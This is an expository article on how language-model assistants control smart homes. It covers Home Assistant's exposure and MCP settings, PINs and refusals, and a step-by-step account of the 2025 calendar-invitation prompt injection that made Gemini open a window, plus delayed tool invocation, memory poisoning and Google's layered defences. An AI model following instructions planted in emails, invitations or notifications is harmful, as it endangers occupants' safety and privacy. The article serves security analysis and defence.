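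The developers were mainly concerned with reliability. Home Assistant warned that models present wrong guesses as fact, and that a large set of tools confuses them, especially smaller models. Intents also came with a settings page where owners could choose which devices the voice assistant could reach. The developers did not discuss prompt injection, but a short list of tools limits an attacker as much as it limits a confused model, because the hub refuses any call outside the list.

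In Home Assistant, owners limit what a language model can do by choosing which entities (individual devices, sensors and other items) to expose to it. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*, this keeps people from accidentally operating sensitive devices, such as locks and garage doors, by voice.

When an owner exposes an entity to the assistant, the model can use every action the assistant supports for it. The model operates a lock with the same two general tools that switch a lamp on and off, where "on" locks the door and "off" unlocks it. An owner who exposes a lock so they can say "lock up" at bedtime therefore also lets the model unlock it. In 2016, SmartThings apps that needed only to lock a door were likewise able to unlock it.

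The owner can get around this with scripts, which the model can call as tools. For example, the owner can expose a script that only locks the front door and leave the lock itself unexposed. The model can then lock the door but has no tool to unlock it.

A script can also let the model control devices the owner has not exposed to it, since the script runs whatever steps the owner wrote. If a script called "let the cleaner in" unlocks the back door, exposing the script lets the model unlock that door even if the lock itself is not exposed. Home Assistant requires owners to expose scripts one at a time, which makes accidental exposure less likely. But the hub does not enforce conditions in a script's description, so if the description is "only when the cleaner is at the door", the model still decides whether the cleaner is there.

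The narrow interface was a default that developers could replace. In its first notice about the interface, on 20 May 2024, Home Assistant invited add-on developers to write their own versions for "more advanced access".

### What owners expose without choosing to

Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes exposure as opt-in for every entity, but in a December 2024 forum thread, *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, an owner with more than 6,000 entities complained that Home Assistant exposed each new device's entities automatically. Adding one piece of network equipment had exposed 69 ports and interfaces, and the owner worried that a misinterpreted command would turn off an important one. Another owner had just removed over 200 entities that the model did not need.

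The developers responded within weeks with a setting that lets owners turn automatic exposure on or off, announced in *2025.1* (Frenck, 2025). Some lists were still long after that. In April 2026 one owner reported finding 397 exposed entities and cutting them to 94 (*Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*).

Automatic exposure leaves some devices out. In test code from November 2024, Home Assistant's developers turned it on for the connection to Alexa and checked which types of entity became available. Media players, door sensors and temperature sensors did, as did heating and cooling controls in a related test, but locks did not. The hub also did not allow a group called "all locks" to be exposed at all. Automatic exposure to Alexa was off until the test turned it on, so "opt-in" describes that connection better than it describes Assist as owners experienced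 it.

In the tests, the hub saved its decision about whether to expose an entity the first time it checked, and changing the automatic exposure setting later did not alter that decision. An owner who turns the setting off would probably still have to manually remove devices added earlier.

The default also depends on how the hub classifies a device. *Best practices with Assist* mentions a main water valve that the hub might classify only as a switch. An electric door release wired to a smart relay could also appear as a switch rather than a lock, and the hub might then expose it along with the lamp switches.

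Home Assistant advises owners to expose as few entities as possible, but the reasons it gives are speed and cost. Each exposed entity adds to the text the model has to process. For models that run on a computer at home, Home Assistant's *Ollama* recommends exposing fewer than 25 entities. The owner with 397 exposed entities cut the list because it had filled the model's context, and did not mention security. Owners therefore have a reason to keep the list short even if they aren't thinking about security, but that reason is weaker with a large cloud model that can handle hundreds of entities.

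### Connecting an outside assistant

By late 2026 Home Assistant offered a much broader set of tools alongside the narrow one. The narrow set, now called "Device control", still reaches only exposed entities. The broad set, called "Home Assistant", can read all entities, logs and history, and perform any action, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*. Version 2026.12, released on 2 December, also lets models add integrations (the software that connects the hub to a brand of device or a service) and reorganise rooms and devices, according to Releasebot's copy of the *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026).

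Only administrators can use the broad set. It does not work through voice satellites, small units with a microphone and speaker that owners place around the house, so a guest cannot use it by speaking to one.

An owner can also give these tools to an assistant that Home Assistant's developers did not write, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which language models find and call outside tools:

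1. The owner copies a web address from the hub's settings into the app.
2. The app sends the owner to the hub's login page. After the owner signs in, the hub issues the app an access token.
3. The app fetches the list of tools, with their descriptions and instructions for using them.
4. When the model makes a tool call, the app sends it to the hub with the token. The hub carries out the call and returns the result, which goes into the model's context.

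For an app that runs in the cloud, the hub must be reachable from the internet.

On a new installation, the main address requires an administrator account and offers every set of tools, including any that integrations add later. An owner who accepts these settings gives the app far more access than the 2024 interface did. The owner can deselect sets, or use a separate address that offers only Device control and works without an administrator account. Installations that predate the option keep the sets their owners had selected.

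The main address also has a read-only setting, which is off by default. It hides every tool that its developer has not marked as read-only. Home Assistant assumes that an unmarked tool can change or destroy things and reach outside the hub. A tool wrongly marked as read-only would still be available. Read-only access also leaves a privacy risk. With the broad set, the model could read when the front door opened each day last week. If the app can also send email, an attacker could plant an instruction for the model to send those times to someone else.

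The Claude app requires the owner's approval before Claude uses a tool, unless the owner has chosen to always allow that tool. This check is part of the app, so it doesn't protect the hub if the owner connects a different app that lacks one. Researchers have also bypassed confirmations in Google's assistant.

The hub has no access to what else the app has read, such as a stranger's message in an email account the owner has connected to the same app. This is one argument for monitoring MCP traffic separately.

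A second integration uses MCP in the other direction, giving Home Assistant's own conversation agent access to tools from outside services, such as web search. If an owner adds web search, text from web pages enters the context of a model that may also control the heating.

### Unofficial servers and broader tokens

Volunteers have also written MCP servers for Home Assistant. An owner who installs one usually gives it a long-lived access token. The token lets the server control devices in the home, so a security flaw in the server matters as much as one in the hub.

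The Hass-MCP server can accept connections over the network. According to its documentation, anyone who can reach the port in this mode can call any tool, including ones that unlock doors. The more elaborate ha-mcp can use a secret web address as its credential, so anyone who obtains the address can use the server. Owners can require a Home Assistant login instead. ha-mcp's tools for editing the hub's files are off by default.

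In March 2026 two flaws in ha-mcp became public. Both were in a form that asked the owner to approve a connection:

- The form accepted a web address for the hub from anyone, without a login, and the server then sent a request to that address without checking it. NVD's *CVE-2026-32111* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that an attacker could submit addresses inside the home network and learn from the errors what was there.
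- The form also inserted text supplied by a visitor into its own page without making it harmless. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32112* (2026), an attacker could run code in the browser of the person operating the server, but only after persuading that person to follow a doctored link. OSV lists the severity as 6.8 out of 10, or medium.

Both flaws affected only a beta login mode that owners had to set up deliberately, and version 7.0.0 fixed them. The standard setup, which uses a private address and an existing token, was not vulnerable. The flaws were ordinary web programming errors that could be exploited without a language model. They are limited evidence about how secure such servers are in general, but they show that an owner who adds a server to connect a model also takes on ordinary web security risks.

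People choose broader access because the narrow interface cannot do some useful jobs. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez of Oregon State University wanted models to recover from failures such as a power cut or a broken automation. They rejected the Assist interface because its scope was "very limited" and excluded administrative tasks, and wrote their own tools for the REST interface instead.

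They gave the agent a temporary token that simulated a privileged user's access, which an authorised user could revoke at any time. They kept the agent away from the operating system and network settings, and connected no critical devices. The agent switched real lights on and off and wrote working automations. When they asked for restricted information, the agent tried to get it with its tools and failed. This is small but direct evidence that limiting a model's tools can block access even when the model keeps trying to get it. They named prompt injection as one reason for the limits but did not report a test with injected text.

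Their results weaken the case for broad access a little. On instructions involving several devices, the best model scored 89.9 out of 100, with points lost for both missing and unwanted commands. The best score on failure recovery was 48.6. The failure-recovery test had only 25 cases, and a score near 48 had a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But the four strongest models did much worse on failure recovery, the task that supposedly justified broad access, than on instructions involving several devices. Several of the models tested were older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026, which might do better.

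Nous Research offers a general-purpose agent with a tool for Home Assistant. Its documentation lists lights, heating, shutters and scripts among the things the tool can operate, but not locks. The agent could still unlock a door in any home whose owner has written a script that does it.

### PINs and refusals on other hubs

Home Assistant mainly limits which devices the assistant can reach. Other hubs have relied more on an extra check before a risky action. Google's older assistant asked for a PIN before unlocking a door, and Alexa has generally done the same. Siri has asked the owner to unlock an iPhone first. These checks treat unlocking a door as riskier than locking it, a distinction that Home Assistant's device limits don't make.

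Google set stricter limits at first when it began replacing its assistant with Gemini. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a thread on Google's forum, ElPell asked why Gemini on a Pixel Watch would not open a garage door. A Google community specialist replied in August 2025 that Gemini controls lights and thermostats but blocks actions that could compromise home security, such as unlocking a door. That was before Gemini for Home reached speakers in October 2025, so the rule may be different on speakers or have changed since.

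Refusing to unlock a door is safer than asking for a PIN only if owners accept the refusal. The specialist suggested switching back to Google Assistant, and ElPell did. On another forum, in *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Joe missed being able to unlock the door by voice while pulling into the driveway. One suggestion was to write a rule that unlocks the door when a spare smart plug, with nothing connected to it, turns on. The command would reach Gemini as a request to turn on a plug, so the door would unlock without a PIN, which is less safe than Google Assistant's PIN requirement.

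Google also lets owners create such rules in ordinary language. Google's *Bring home the magic of Gemini* gives the example "Lock the doors and turn off the lights at bedtime". The example shows that Google expects the model to write rules that involve locks, although locking the doors is harmless in most homes.

A PIN can work well against instructions planted in a stranger's email, because the attacker does not know the PIN and so cannot include it. This depends on software outside the model checking the PIN, and on the PIN staying out of the model's context. If the owner spoke the PIN earlier in the same conversation and the assistant kept the text, the attacker could plant an instruction to reuse it.

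The Matter standard lets a lock require a PIN with each remote unlock command, so the lock can reject a command that passed every check in the hub. But if the hub stores the PIN and adds it to every command for convenience, the PIN check no longer depends on the owner.

Whether an owner can keep an assistant from reaching a single device depends on how the device is connected. Owners who link Alexa or Google's assistant through Home Assistant can choose which of them may reach each entity, using a list with separate boxes for Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa. Devices that connect to Google through their makers' clouds bypass that list.

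### One home under three settings

Suppose a home has lights, a boiler with a thermostat, a motorised shutter over a ground-floor window, a front-door lock and a camera, all connected to Home Assistant. The owner uses an assistant that also reads email. Suppose too that Home Assistant automatically exposes the shutter, but not the camera, to the assistant. This is an assumption because Home Assistant's tests did not cover shutters or cameras.

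| Setting | What the assistant can operate | Worst action |
|---|---|---|
| Lights only | The lights | Switching off every light while someone is on the stairs |
| Default exposure | The lights, boiler and shutter | Opening the shutter while the house is empty |
| Administrator token | All five devices and the hub's settings | Unlocking the door and creating a rule that unlocks it again every night |

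If the model can control only lights, an attack is mostly a nuisance, though a fall on dark stairs can be serious. The model can also read which lights are on, a clue to whether anyone is home, but an attacker would need some way to retrieve that information.

The default settings let the model control the boiler, and switching it off during a hard frost could burst a pipe, so it is debatable whether the shutter is the worst action. The lock is not exposed by default, but the model can still operate it through any rule that connects it to an exposed device. For example, if the owner has followed the advice about the spare plug, the model can open the front door with a single call to switch on the plug.

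An administrator token removes the remaining limits. The assistant could switch off the camera, if the camera allows it, and then unlock the door. It could also leave behind a rule, which is more dangerous than the first unlocking because it would remain even if the owner noticed something odd and disconnected the assistant. The door code planted through SmartThings would likewise have outlasted the stolen token.

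An email from a stranger can trigger any of these actions, because the hub gives text the same permissions whether or not the owner wrote it.

The administrator rule keeps the broad tools from a guest who speaks to a voice satellite. But when an owner with an administrator account types a request to summarise the morning's mail, the whole request runs with that account's rights, so the rule doesn't block those tools if the model follows an instruction in one of the emails.

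An automation can query a model without the owner present. In 2024, Home Assistant gave the example of an automation that sends the state of a media player to a model every time the song changes. The model answers whether the song is country music, and the hub skips it if the answer is yes. Home Assistant considered the impact of a wrong answer low, which is right for a model without tools, because a malicious song title could at most cause a skipped song. But if the owner has given the same model Device control, the title reaches a model that can also open a shutter.

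Owners can choose the tools for each conversation agent separately. Home Assistant suggests running one agent for conversation, with no tools, and another to control the home, because small models struggle to do both. The same split would also keep song titles from reaching an agent that can operate the shutters.

### People who already have access

A partner, guest or former resident may not need to plant text in an email, because they can speak to the assistant, log in with their own account, or use a token they created while they lived there. The hub treats each of these requests as valid.

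Guests and children can access whatever the household's voice assistant can, so an owner who sets up voice control of the boiler gives that control to everyone in the room. A parent in the thread about automatic exposure wanted to limit the set of entities before letting the children use a language model, but Home Assistant could shorten the list only for everyone. In *Adding more Assist-ants*, a 2025 forum discussion, an owner with several assistants found that devices could be exposed to Assist as a whole but not to individual assistants. Home Assistant's developer documentation also describes a single exposure list for all the hub's own agents.

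PINs only partly solve this. A PIN shows that the speaker knows a number, and in a shared home several people know it. The PIN keeps out a visitor who has never heard it, but it stops a former partner only if somebody changes it after the partner moves out.

A partner with an administrator account can do more with a language model than with the old voice assistant. The hub already kept a history of doors, lights and temperatures, but finding a pattern in it took some patience. With the broad tool set, the partner can ask in one sentence when the other person came home each evening last week. Asking for a rule that turns off the heating whenever that person is alone would be about as easy. The administrator rule does not prevent this misuse, because the partner is an administrator. The documentation shows that these uses are possible, but not how often they happen.

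Changing the Wi-Fi password does not necessarily end a former resident's access to the hub. A cloud app such as Claude reaches the hub over the internet with its own token, so the connection could keep working from another city. The remaining household could not read the conversations, which would be in the former resident's account. To end that access, someone has to remove the person's account or tokens from the hub, and may first have to find out that they exist.

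The December 2026 release of Home Assistant made that search easier. According to Releasebot, it shows when a long-lived access token was last used. If a token was used yesterday and nobody in the house recognises it, there is a strong reason to delete it. A token that has been idle for a year is also worth deleting, since its holder could start using it again. This helps only if an administrator checks the list, and in some homes the only administrator is someone who has moved out.

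## 2025: the calendar invitation attack on Gemini and Google Home

In August 2025 three security researchers showed that they could open a window in an apartment by sending its occupant a calendar invitation (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!*). They hid instructions in the invitation's title. When the user asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about upcoming events and then thanked it for the answer, the window opened. The same method turned on a boiler and the lights. According to BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini*, the apartment was in Tel Aviv, and the researchers believed this might be the first hack of a generative AI system with physical consequences.

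Nassi and colleagues call such text promptware, meaning prompts engineered to act as malware. They describe their version as targeted because the attacker picks the victim and the outcome in advance, whereas Mirai found its victims at random.

### How Gemini divided its work

In early 2025 Gemini consisted of a central language model, which the researchers call the orchestrator, and a set of agents. The orchestrator responded to the user, planned the steps a request needed and assigned each step to an agent. Each agent handled one service and had its own tools. The Calendar agent could list, create, change and delete events, and the Google Home agent could operate lights, thermostats and other appliances. Other agents handled Gmail and Google Drive, and on Android phones a Utilities agent could open apps and web pages.

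Google had built two limits into this design. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so a Calendar agent that had just read a malicious event could not call the Google Home agent itself. Each agent also worked in a private context and returned only its output to the orchestrator, so the Google Home agent had no access to the calendar.

The orchestrator's own context contained the conversation so far, including what the agents had returned. If the user asked about meetings and then said something else, the list of meetings was still in that context when the model selected its next action.

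### From the invitation to the open window

The attack on the window went through six steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation to the owner's Google account, with the instructions in its title. On permissive settings, Google Calendar adds the event without waiting for the owner to accept it.
2. The owner asks Gemini about the coming week. The orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which fetches the events.
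3. The Calendar agent returns the events to the orchestrator. The attacker's title enters the shared context along with the genuine ones.
4. Gemini answers the question. The planted text tells the model to do nothing further until the user gives a polite reply, such as "thanks".
5. The owner thanks Gemini. The planted text is still in the context, and the orchestrator starts the Google Home agent with a command to open the window.
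6. Google Home passes the command on, and the window opens.

The attackers worded the title to look as if the calendar data had ended partway through and the user's instructions had begun. A calendar program would have displayed all of it as one long, odd title, but a language model cannot reliably tell a real boundary from a typed imitation.

The Google Home agent's tool took a short phrase in plain English as input, much like one an owner might say to a speaker, so the hub had no basis for rejecting it.

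The researchers used a similar title with a different command for the boiler. They also recorded a video of the lights coming on, but their paper's appendix repeats the text for the window where the text for the lights should be.

The attacker can't choose when the window opens, and an owner who says thanks in the living room would probably hear it. But the home attacks worked through Gemini's phone app, which people also use at the office or on holiday. A burglar would have to keep checking the window, though Nassi and colleagues point out that an absent owner might not notice a change at home for hours or days.

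The researchers did not try to open a door, but they listed unlocking doors among a burglar's possible aims and locks among the devices Google Home could control. If Gemini's block on unlocking doors already applied during the tests, it evidently did not cover motorised windows, although an open ground-floor window is about as useful to a burglar as an unlocked door.

### Why the attack waited for a thank-you

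The pause before the command bypassed another of Google's protections. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found both the protection and the bypass, and described them in 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*.

In November 2023, Rehberger found that planted instructions could make Google's assistant, then called Bard, use its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the more sensitive tool that opened the user's email and documents. Google had apparently foreseen the danger. After the assistant read material from an untrusted source, it would not use the email and documents tool in the same turn (one request and its answer).

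The block lasted only until the end of the turn, so Rehberger sent an email with instructions that applied to whatever the user asked next. When the user had the assistant read the email, nothing obvious happened. At the user's next request, the assistant searched their Google Drive for a document about cats and added its text to the conversation.

Rehberger later called this technique "delayed tool invocation". The attacker plants an instruction that takes effect only when the user later sends a harmless reply. By then the assistant is no longer reading the untrusted material, so the model can treat the tool call as a response to the user.

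Rehberger reported the method to Google that November, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue. The harm was limited at the time because Google had closed the known route for sending stolen text out of the chat. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if Google added tools that could write or post things rather than just look them up. A tool that opens the windows in a home poses the same problem because it also takes actions.

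Rehberger then used the delay to attack Gemini's long-term memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a user asks for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein. The document makes Gemini end the summary with a friendly question. If the user answers with a word like "yes", Gemini saves false facts, including that the user is 102 years old. Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024, and Google rated its likelihood and impact as low.

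Techzine reported that Google had restricted the links Gemini could display, which stopped the known leaks, but had taken no further steps against delayed tool invocation, the underlying cause.

Nassi and colleagues ran into the same protection when they tried to reach other agents from the calendar. Yair's later account, SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), explains that Google's measures stopped planted text from activating an unrelated agent immediately, and credits Rehberger with the solution of delaying the activation. In the team's tests, the delay worked for every kind of tool except the long-term ones, which save memories and schedule recurring actions. Yair suspected that Google checked those more strictly. Rehberger had written to the memory a few months earlier, so Google may have tightened that check in between.

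### Why separating the agents did not help

The attack broke neither of Gemini's rules about agents. The Calendar agent never started the Google Home agent, and the Google Home agent never read the invitation. The orchestrator connected them. It received everything the Calendar agent returned, and it was the only part of the system allowed to start other agents.

The planted text reached the orchestrator as part of the answer to the owner's question. Google could not simply withhold event titles from the orchestrator, because the owner had asked what the events were. Private contexts protect against an agent seeing more than it needs, but here the harmful text was in the part that the agent was supposed to pass on.

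The orchestrator was a confused deputy, like the SmartThings alarm app that responded to a forged warning. Checking where a message came from would have protected SmartThings, but a similar check is harder in Gemini's case because the invitation did come from the calendar and the command to open the window did come from the orchestrator. To catch the attack, Gemini would have had to track whether a stranger's text had influenced the command.

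Rehberger had recommended a rule that does roughly this. Once the assistant had read untrusted material, it would ask for confirmation before every sensitive tool call for the rest of the conversation. The drawback would be frequent prompts, since an owner who began the day by asking about meetings would then have to confirm each change to the heating.

### The fourteen scenarios

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios and sort them into five classes, according to how far the planted text gets:

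- **Short-term context poisoning** changes what Gemini tells the user within one conversation. One invitation made Google Assistant read out a false medical result followed by abuse. Another made Gemini recommend a Kickstarter project after the user thanked it. The researchers argue that a link to a fake login page would work the same way.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** plants false information that lasts into later conversations. The researchers include it for completeness and cite Rehberger's work instead of repeating it.
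- **Tool misuse** turns the agent that read the invitation against the user. The Calendar agent deleted a random event, and in another test added one.
- **Automatic agent invocation** moves from one agent to another, as when a calendar entry leads to a command for Google Home. The window, the boiler and the lights belong here.
- **Automatic app invocation** uses the Utilities agent to open other apps on an Android phone. It accounts for the remaining six scenarios.

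The last class matters for the home too, because a phone has a camera and is often indoors. In one test, Gemini opened a Zoom link after the user thanked it, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video. The user had allowed Zoom to use the camera for ordinary calls. In another test, Gemini opened a web page run by the researchers, which revealed the phone's internet address and approximate location and started a file download.

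The researchers also used web addresses to extract information. They had Gemini build an address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings and open it, so the titles appeared in the receiving server's records. They obtained the subject of one email by planting text in the subject line of another. A burglar could use a list of meetings to work out when a home would be empty, though the researchers did not combine this with the attack on the window.

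The researchers demonstrated 11 of the 14 scenarios themselves, including all three involving household devices. Of the other three, the false memories were Rehberger's work, and phishing was extrapolated from the Kickstarter test. The last, a worm that would collect a victim's contacts and email the same planted text to them, was inferred from the results of the other tests.

### What the attacker needed

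The team attacked only their own Gemini accounts, in a controlled setting. They used the same version of the software that Google was running for its customers, which makes the result much stronger than one from a test application. A video shows that the window can open, but the team gave no success rates, so it is unknown how often the same invitation would work.

The attacker had to know the victim's email address, and the victim needed a suitable device connected to Google Home. The boiler and the lights are realistic targets in many homes, but motorised windows are probably much rarer.

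The invitation also had to reach the calendar. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Known senders include the user's contacts, people in the same organisation and anyone the user has dealt with before.

When Google introduced the known-sender option in 2022, the default was to accept invitations from everyone, according to gHacks' *Google is adding another option to combat Google Calendar spam*. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to have kept that default. Google warns that the stricter setting can reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts, and the researchers thought this warning would discourage people from switching.

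Google Calendar's default seems to have changed since. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says that by default the calendar automatically adds events only from senders the user has interacted with before. That would keep a stranger's invitation out of the calendar, but Google then sends the invitation as an email, which Gemini can also read. The researchers had already planted instructions in email subject lines to start a Zoom call and to leak data, though they did not report using an email against a household device.

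A known-sender rule does not protect the owner from people they know. Nassi and colleagues mention a spouse or boss who wants to find out where someone is, and a former friend who wants to get into the apartment through the window. Such people are likely to be in the owner's contacts already. A former partner who no longer has any account or token on the hub might still be able to send an invitation.

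The attack worked only if the owner asked Gemini about their calendar or email and then replied. Security researchers often distinguish attacks that need a click or other action by the victim from "zero-click" attacks, which need none. Nassi and colleagues placed theirs in between, because people check their meetings several times a day anyway. An attentive owner had some chance of spotting the attack, since the strange title appeared in the calendar and the Calendar agent included it in its output. An owner who relies on the assistant instead of opening the calendar is less likely to notice it.

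Attackers can send the invitation to more people with almost no extra work, and they can reword the text in many ways, so blocking one version would not stop the others. The researchers also warned of untargeted attacks. For example, an attacker could put instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps and wait for people nearby to ask Gemini where to eat. The researchers did not test this attack, which would not require an email address.

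### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They gave each scenario a likelihood score and an impact grade, and used a matrix to combine the two into a risk rating.

The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each worth up to three points. For the window they are:

| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
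|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or smartphone | 3 |
| Expertise | Computing skills at about the level of a bachelor's degree | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | The attack is possible at any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | A frequent request, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5. Scores from 2.4 to 3.0 count as "very likely".

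The researchers graded financial, operational, safety and privacy impact separately and used the highest grade as the overall impact. They rated the financial impact of opening the window negligible and the operational impact minor, since the owner can close it again. They rated the safety impact severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact critical because somebody could photograph the owner at home. A critical impact and a likelihood of "very likely" give a critical risk, the highest rating in the matrix.

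Opening the window gets the top rating because someone could then photograph the inside of the home. This seems a stretch, since a photographer can see through most closed windows as well. On safety alone, which includes the risk of burglary, the rating would have been "very high", one step lower.

"Likelihood" is a misleading name for the first score, because its six factors measure how easy the attack is. The researchers also call the score "practicality", which fits better. The factors don't measure how many people want to open a stranger's window, how many homes have a window that Google Home can open, or how often Gemini follows the planted text. An attack can score 2.5 even if nobody has ever used it on a victim. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against,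 and both could be true of an attack with this score.

Some of the points are also open to dispute. Less than a day of preparation is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who already has a text that works, but the researchers may well have needed longer to find the first one. Taking one point off any factor lowers the average to 14/6, or about 2.33, which rates as only "likely". The risk rating for the window would then drop from critical to very high. The ratings for the boiler and the lights would stay at high, because the matrix gives a moderate impact the same rating at both likelihood levels.

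That high rating for the lights also shows how coarse the scale is. The researchers count actions with a negligible effect on the user's surroundings, such as switching the lights off, as having a moderate safety impact. Combined with a likelihood of "very likely", this makes switching the lights off a high risk. A boiler that runs for days in an empty home gets the same rating, although it wastes more energy and may be more dangerous.

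### Recounting the 73%

The figure that Nassi and colleagues put in their summary is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Their own list gives a slightly different number:

| Initial risk | Scenarios | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the window, streaming video, leaking emails, worm | 4 |
| Very high | Leaking meetings, phishing | 2 |
| High | Boiler, lights, abusive content, locating the user | 4 |
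| Medium | Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | 3 |
| Low | False information in memory | 1 |

Ten of the 14 scenarios are high or worse, which is 71%. The 73% may come from counting one scenario twice. The researchers' main table has two rows for streaming video, one for each way of delivering the planted text, and 11 out of 15 is 73%. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* also reported that the team showed 15 exploits. Leaving out the three scenarios that the team did not carry out also gives 73% (8 out of 11).

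The 73% figure is a share of the scenarios that the researchers chose to list, not a Gemini user's chance of serious harm. If they had counted the boiler and the lights as one scenario, or added three more kinds of spam, the percentage would have changed even though Gemini was just as safe. A difference of two percentage points hardly matters by comparison.

The ratings apply to Gemini before Google's fixes. Nassi and colleagues estimated that a combination of defences would lower all of them to medium or below.

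### From disclosure to Google's reply

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme. They included videos and separately asked several Google employees to pass the report to the right people. Google asked for 90 days to develop and release fixes, and the two sides met online on 6 March.

The 90 days ran out in late May. On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper. The findings became public in early August, more than five months after the report. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 6 August. The team demonstrated the attack that week at Black Hat, a security conference. Android Authority reported that they controlled lights, windows and a boiler there. The researchers spoke at a second conference on 10 August,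 according to DEF CON's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025).

Google thanked the researchers in a statement and described a "focused, high-priority effort" to deal with the problems. It said that more confirmation prompts, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted instructions had reached all users before the findings became public. Google had described similar defences in a blog post that June. Nassi and colleagues noted that those defences had either failed or not yet been in place when they ran their tests.

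The statement also called the team's methods "theoretical". The word fits the phishing and the worm, which the researchers argued were possible but did not demonstrate. It could also mean that Google knew of no real victims, though the statement does not say so. But it is wrong for the window, the boiler and the lights, because the researchers operated real devices through Google's production software and sent Google the videos. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) called the same work "really good research on practical attacks".

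The longer version of Google's statement, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair also published on their project website, fits poorly with the word. It credits the researchers with helping Google to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack", and describes rerunning their prompts, with many variations, to check the fixes. Using a calendar invitation to open a window was new, but Rehberger had reported the delay that made it work to Google 15 months before Nassi and colleagues made their report.

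## 2025 to 2026: Google's fixes and the attack that got past them

After the calendar attack, Google strengthened its defences against planted instructions. These defences work at several points between when a stranger's text arrives and when a device moves. On 17 August 2025 Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar attack, reported a way to bypass the defences.

### The layers around Gemini

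Google's first defense is to train Gemini on examples of attacks so that it more often ignores instructions it finds in a document, which Google calls model hardening. Google DeepMind (2025) described software that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, because searching by hand is slow. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one method in which a second model writes candidate injections and receives a score for each. Google then tests the resulting injections in many different conversations, since a real attacker would not know what the user had said earlier.

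Hardening the model helped, but attacks still often succeeded. SecurityWeek reported on an automated attack that discards weak attempts, refines promising ones, and needs no knowledge of how the model works. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Later models may resist better, but a defence that fails about half the time against a persistent attacker cannot protect a window on its own, and Google has put other protections around the model.

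Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five defenses. One uses classifiers, separate models trained to recognise malicious instructions, to scan the emails and files that Gemini is about to use. Gemini leaves out any material that looks malicious, and gives no answer if all of it does. Google trained the classifiers partly on attacks that outside researchers had reported. The classifiers assess new text by its resemblance to known examples, so a sufficiently unusual attack can still get through.

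Google also surrounds the material with reminders telling the model to do the user's task and ignore any other instructions. These reminders are also text in the model's context, and the model may not always follow them.

Link checks mainly protect against data leaks. Gemini does not load images from outside addresses, because loading one can send data to whoever runs the address. It also checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious ones with a short notice.

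Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions. In Google's example, a user asks it to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini displays the three it found and waits for approval. Google told Nassi and colleagues in its full statement that it had since applied confirmations broadly to risky operations, including device control and actions that cross from one application to another. Both categories include opening a window after the user asks about the calendar.

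Google also restricted the sequences of actions that had made the calendar attack possible. According to SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, Google stopped planted text from triggering a chain of tools and prevented delayed tool invocation. These limits are rules in ordinary software, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. Gavish (2026) explained in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a central policy engine governs tool chaining, confirmations and link cleaning. Google can change these rules by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

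The last of the five layers is a notice to the user. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* says Gemini warns the user when it finds suspicious content and may leave some or all of it out of its answer. If planted text gets past Google's defences, the user sees an ordinary answer with no warning.

Gavish wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". When Google learns of a new attack, it adds the attack to a catalogue, generates variants, and uses them to retrain its classifiers and test its defences. It runs the tests with and without a given defence to measure that defence's effect. Gavish reported that hardening had lowered the success rate of attacks but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell from this how much protection each layer adds.

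### From calendar entries to notifications

For the new attack, Yair planted instructions in messages instead of calendar invitations. On Android phones, Gemini's Utilities agent can read notifications aloud, including those from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and SMS. A stranger who triggers a notification can therefore put text into Gemini's context once the owner asks to hear the notifications. The attacker doesn't need to install anything on the phone. The Hacker News noted that Gemini on iPhones and the web lacks this feature, so the attack worked only on Android.

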